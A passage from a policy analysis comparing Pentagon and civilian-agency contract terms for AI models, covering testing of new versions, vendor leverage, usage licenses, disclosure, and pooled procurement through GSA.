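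If the test goes badly, the office can suspend the model. It can go back to the old version only if the developer still offers that version or the contract requires the developer to, and OMB encourages agencies to include that requirement but doesn't make them. If the dates largely determine who gets benefits, the use is presumed to be high-impact. The office then has to reassess the use after a significant change, and a veteran who loses a payment because of a wrong date should be able to ask for a human review.

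The intelligence office starts in a better position. If its network works the way the department's systems did for Claude, the new version can't run there until officials install it. They could test it on 1,000 old reports, find the 30 errors and keep the old version, so there would be no extra errors. They could also tell the developer that it would get no more work until it fixed the dates, and give the work to a competitor in the meantime.

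But all of this depends on officials choosing to run the test. No known term in the department's agreements requires the developer to warn them or correct the fault. If officials skip the test and install the new version to meet the 30-day target, the analysts will get 20 extra wrong dates a day until someone notices. If an analyst misses a meeting between two suspects because of a wrong date, the suspects have no reason to complain, and the public will probably never hear about it.

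The Pentagon's advantage is less clear for an office that uses the same model through GenAI.mil. The portal is unclassified, and the public record doesn't show whether the department or the developer decides when a new version replaces the old one there.

### Power and the will to use it

Defense buyers can demand more from AI developers when they control the network on which a model runs. They can refuse an update or test it for as long as they want on material the developer has never seen, and they give up nothing to keep these powers. A civilian agency that uses a model through the developer's own cloud service has to get similar protection through a contract.

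Usage rights allow a more direct comparison, because GSA and the Pentagon asked for nearly the same thing. GSA proposed a license for any lawful purpose in March 2026 and had narrowed it by June. The Pentagon had secured "lawful operational use" from eight companies by May. This difference suggests that the Pentagon has more leverage, but it could also reflect the circumstances. GSA was drafting general rules for many kinds of supplier, while the Pentagon was choosing partners for a particular job and had just excluded a company that refused. A developer might also accept broader military use because it considers the laws of war a sufficient limit.

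The Pentagon seems to have demanded less testing and documentation than civilian agencies are now required to, even though it had more bargaining power. This is most likely because it had other priorities. In 2025 it wanted quick experiments, and in 2026 it used its leverage to try to remove suppliers' limits. GSA's first draft tried to remove some of the same limits, so the difference isn't due to civilian officials being more cautious by nature.

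GSA changed its draft after receiving more than 75 comments from outside the government that summer. Most were about the interests of the companies that wrote them, but some improved the text for everyone. For example, Will noted that the final definition of sensitive information about how the government uses AI resembles one suggested by the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman. The Pentagon negotiated in private, so until The Intercept's lawsuit, more than a year after the awards, nobody outside could point out that a testing clause was missing.

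The department has good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy that knew which documents a model misreads could write more of them. But an enemy would learn very little from a clause that requires a test or sets a seven-day deadline for reporting changes. Congress and its audit agency, GAO, can also check secret contracts without publishing them.

Civilian agencies' disclosures have limits too. A public list of AI uses shows that an agency has a chatbot, but not how often it is wrong, and an agency can publish a waiver with a vague explanation. An outsider could at least ask about that waiver, whereas the Pentagon doesn't have to reveal that a comparable military use exists.

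### Could civilian agencies bargain together?

A single civilian agency has little leverage over a company like Google, but GSA buys for many agencies. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intends the clause for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalog that agencies order from. A developer that rejects the clause could lose access to all those customers at once. The Defense Department also buys through GSA, so a military office that orders a model from the catalog can get the civilian testing rights that CDAO's own agreements are not known to include.

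Shared buying also makes testing cheaper. Suppose 20 agencies each want to know whether a model follows malicious instructions hidden in documents, and a good test costs $50,000. If each agency ran its own test, they would spend $1 million in total instead of $50,000 for a shared one. The use memo already directs agencies to reuse each other's assessments of AI performance. Each agency would still need to test the model on its own tasks, because a model that is safe from hidden instructions may still misread a benefits letter.

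Pooling won't close the gap in spending, because even if GSA controlled every civilian AI contract, the total would be little more than 1 percent of the Pentagon's. GSA's influence depends more on whether other customers copy its terms. Law Zava recommends the structure of GSA's clause to private companies renewing their own contracts. If banks and hospitals also asked for time to test each new model, developers would have a commercial reason to offer it to everybody, much as computer makers added user logins and audit logs in the 1990s.

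A single clause gives suppliers one text to lobby against, and GSA conceded several points within months. The clause also can't set one error rate that suits both tax forms and medical files, so each agency has to add its own when it places an order. The Pentagon has neither problem when it negotiates an OTA. It could start from GSA's wording on tests and notice, then add the right to approve each new version and a pass mark for each military task.
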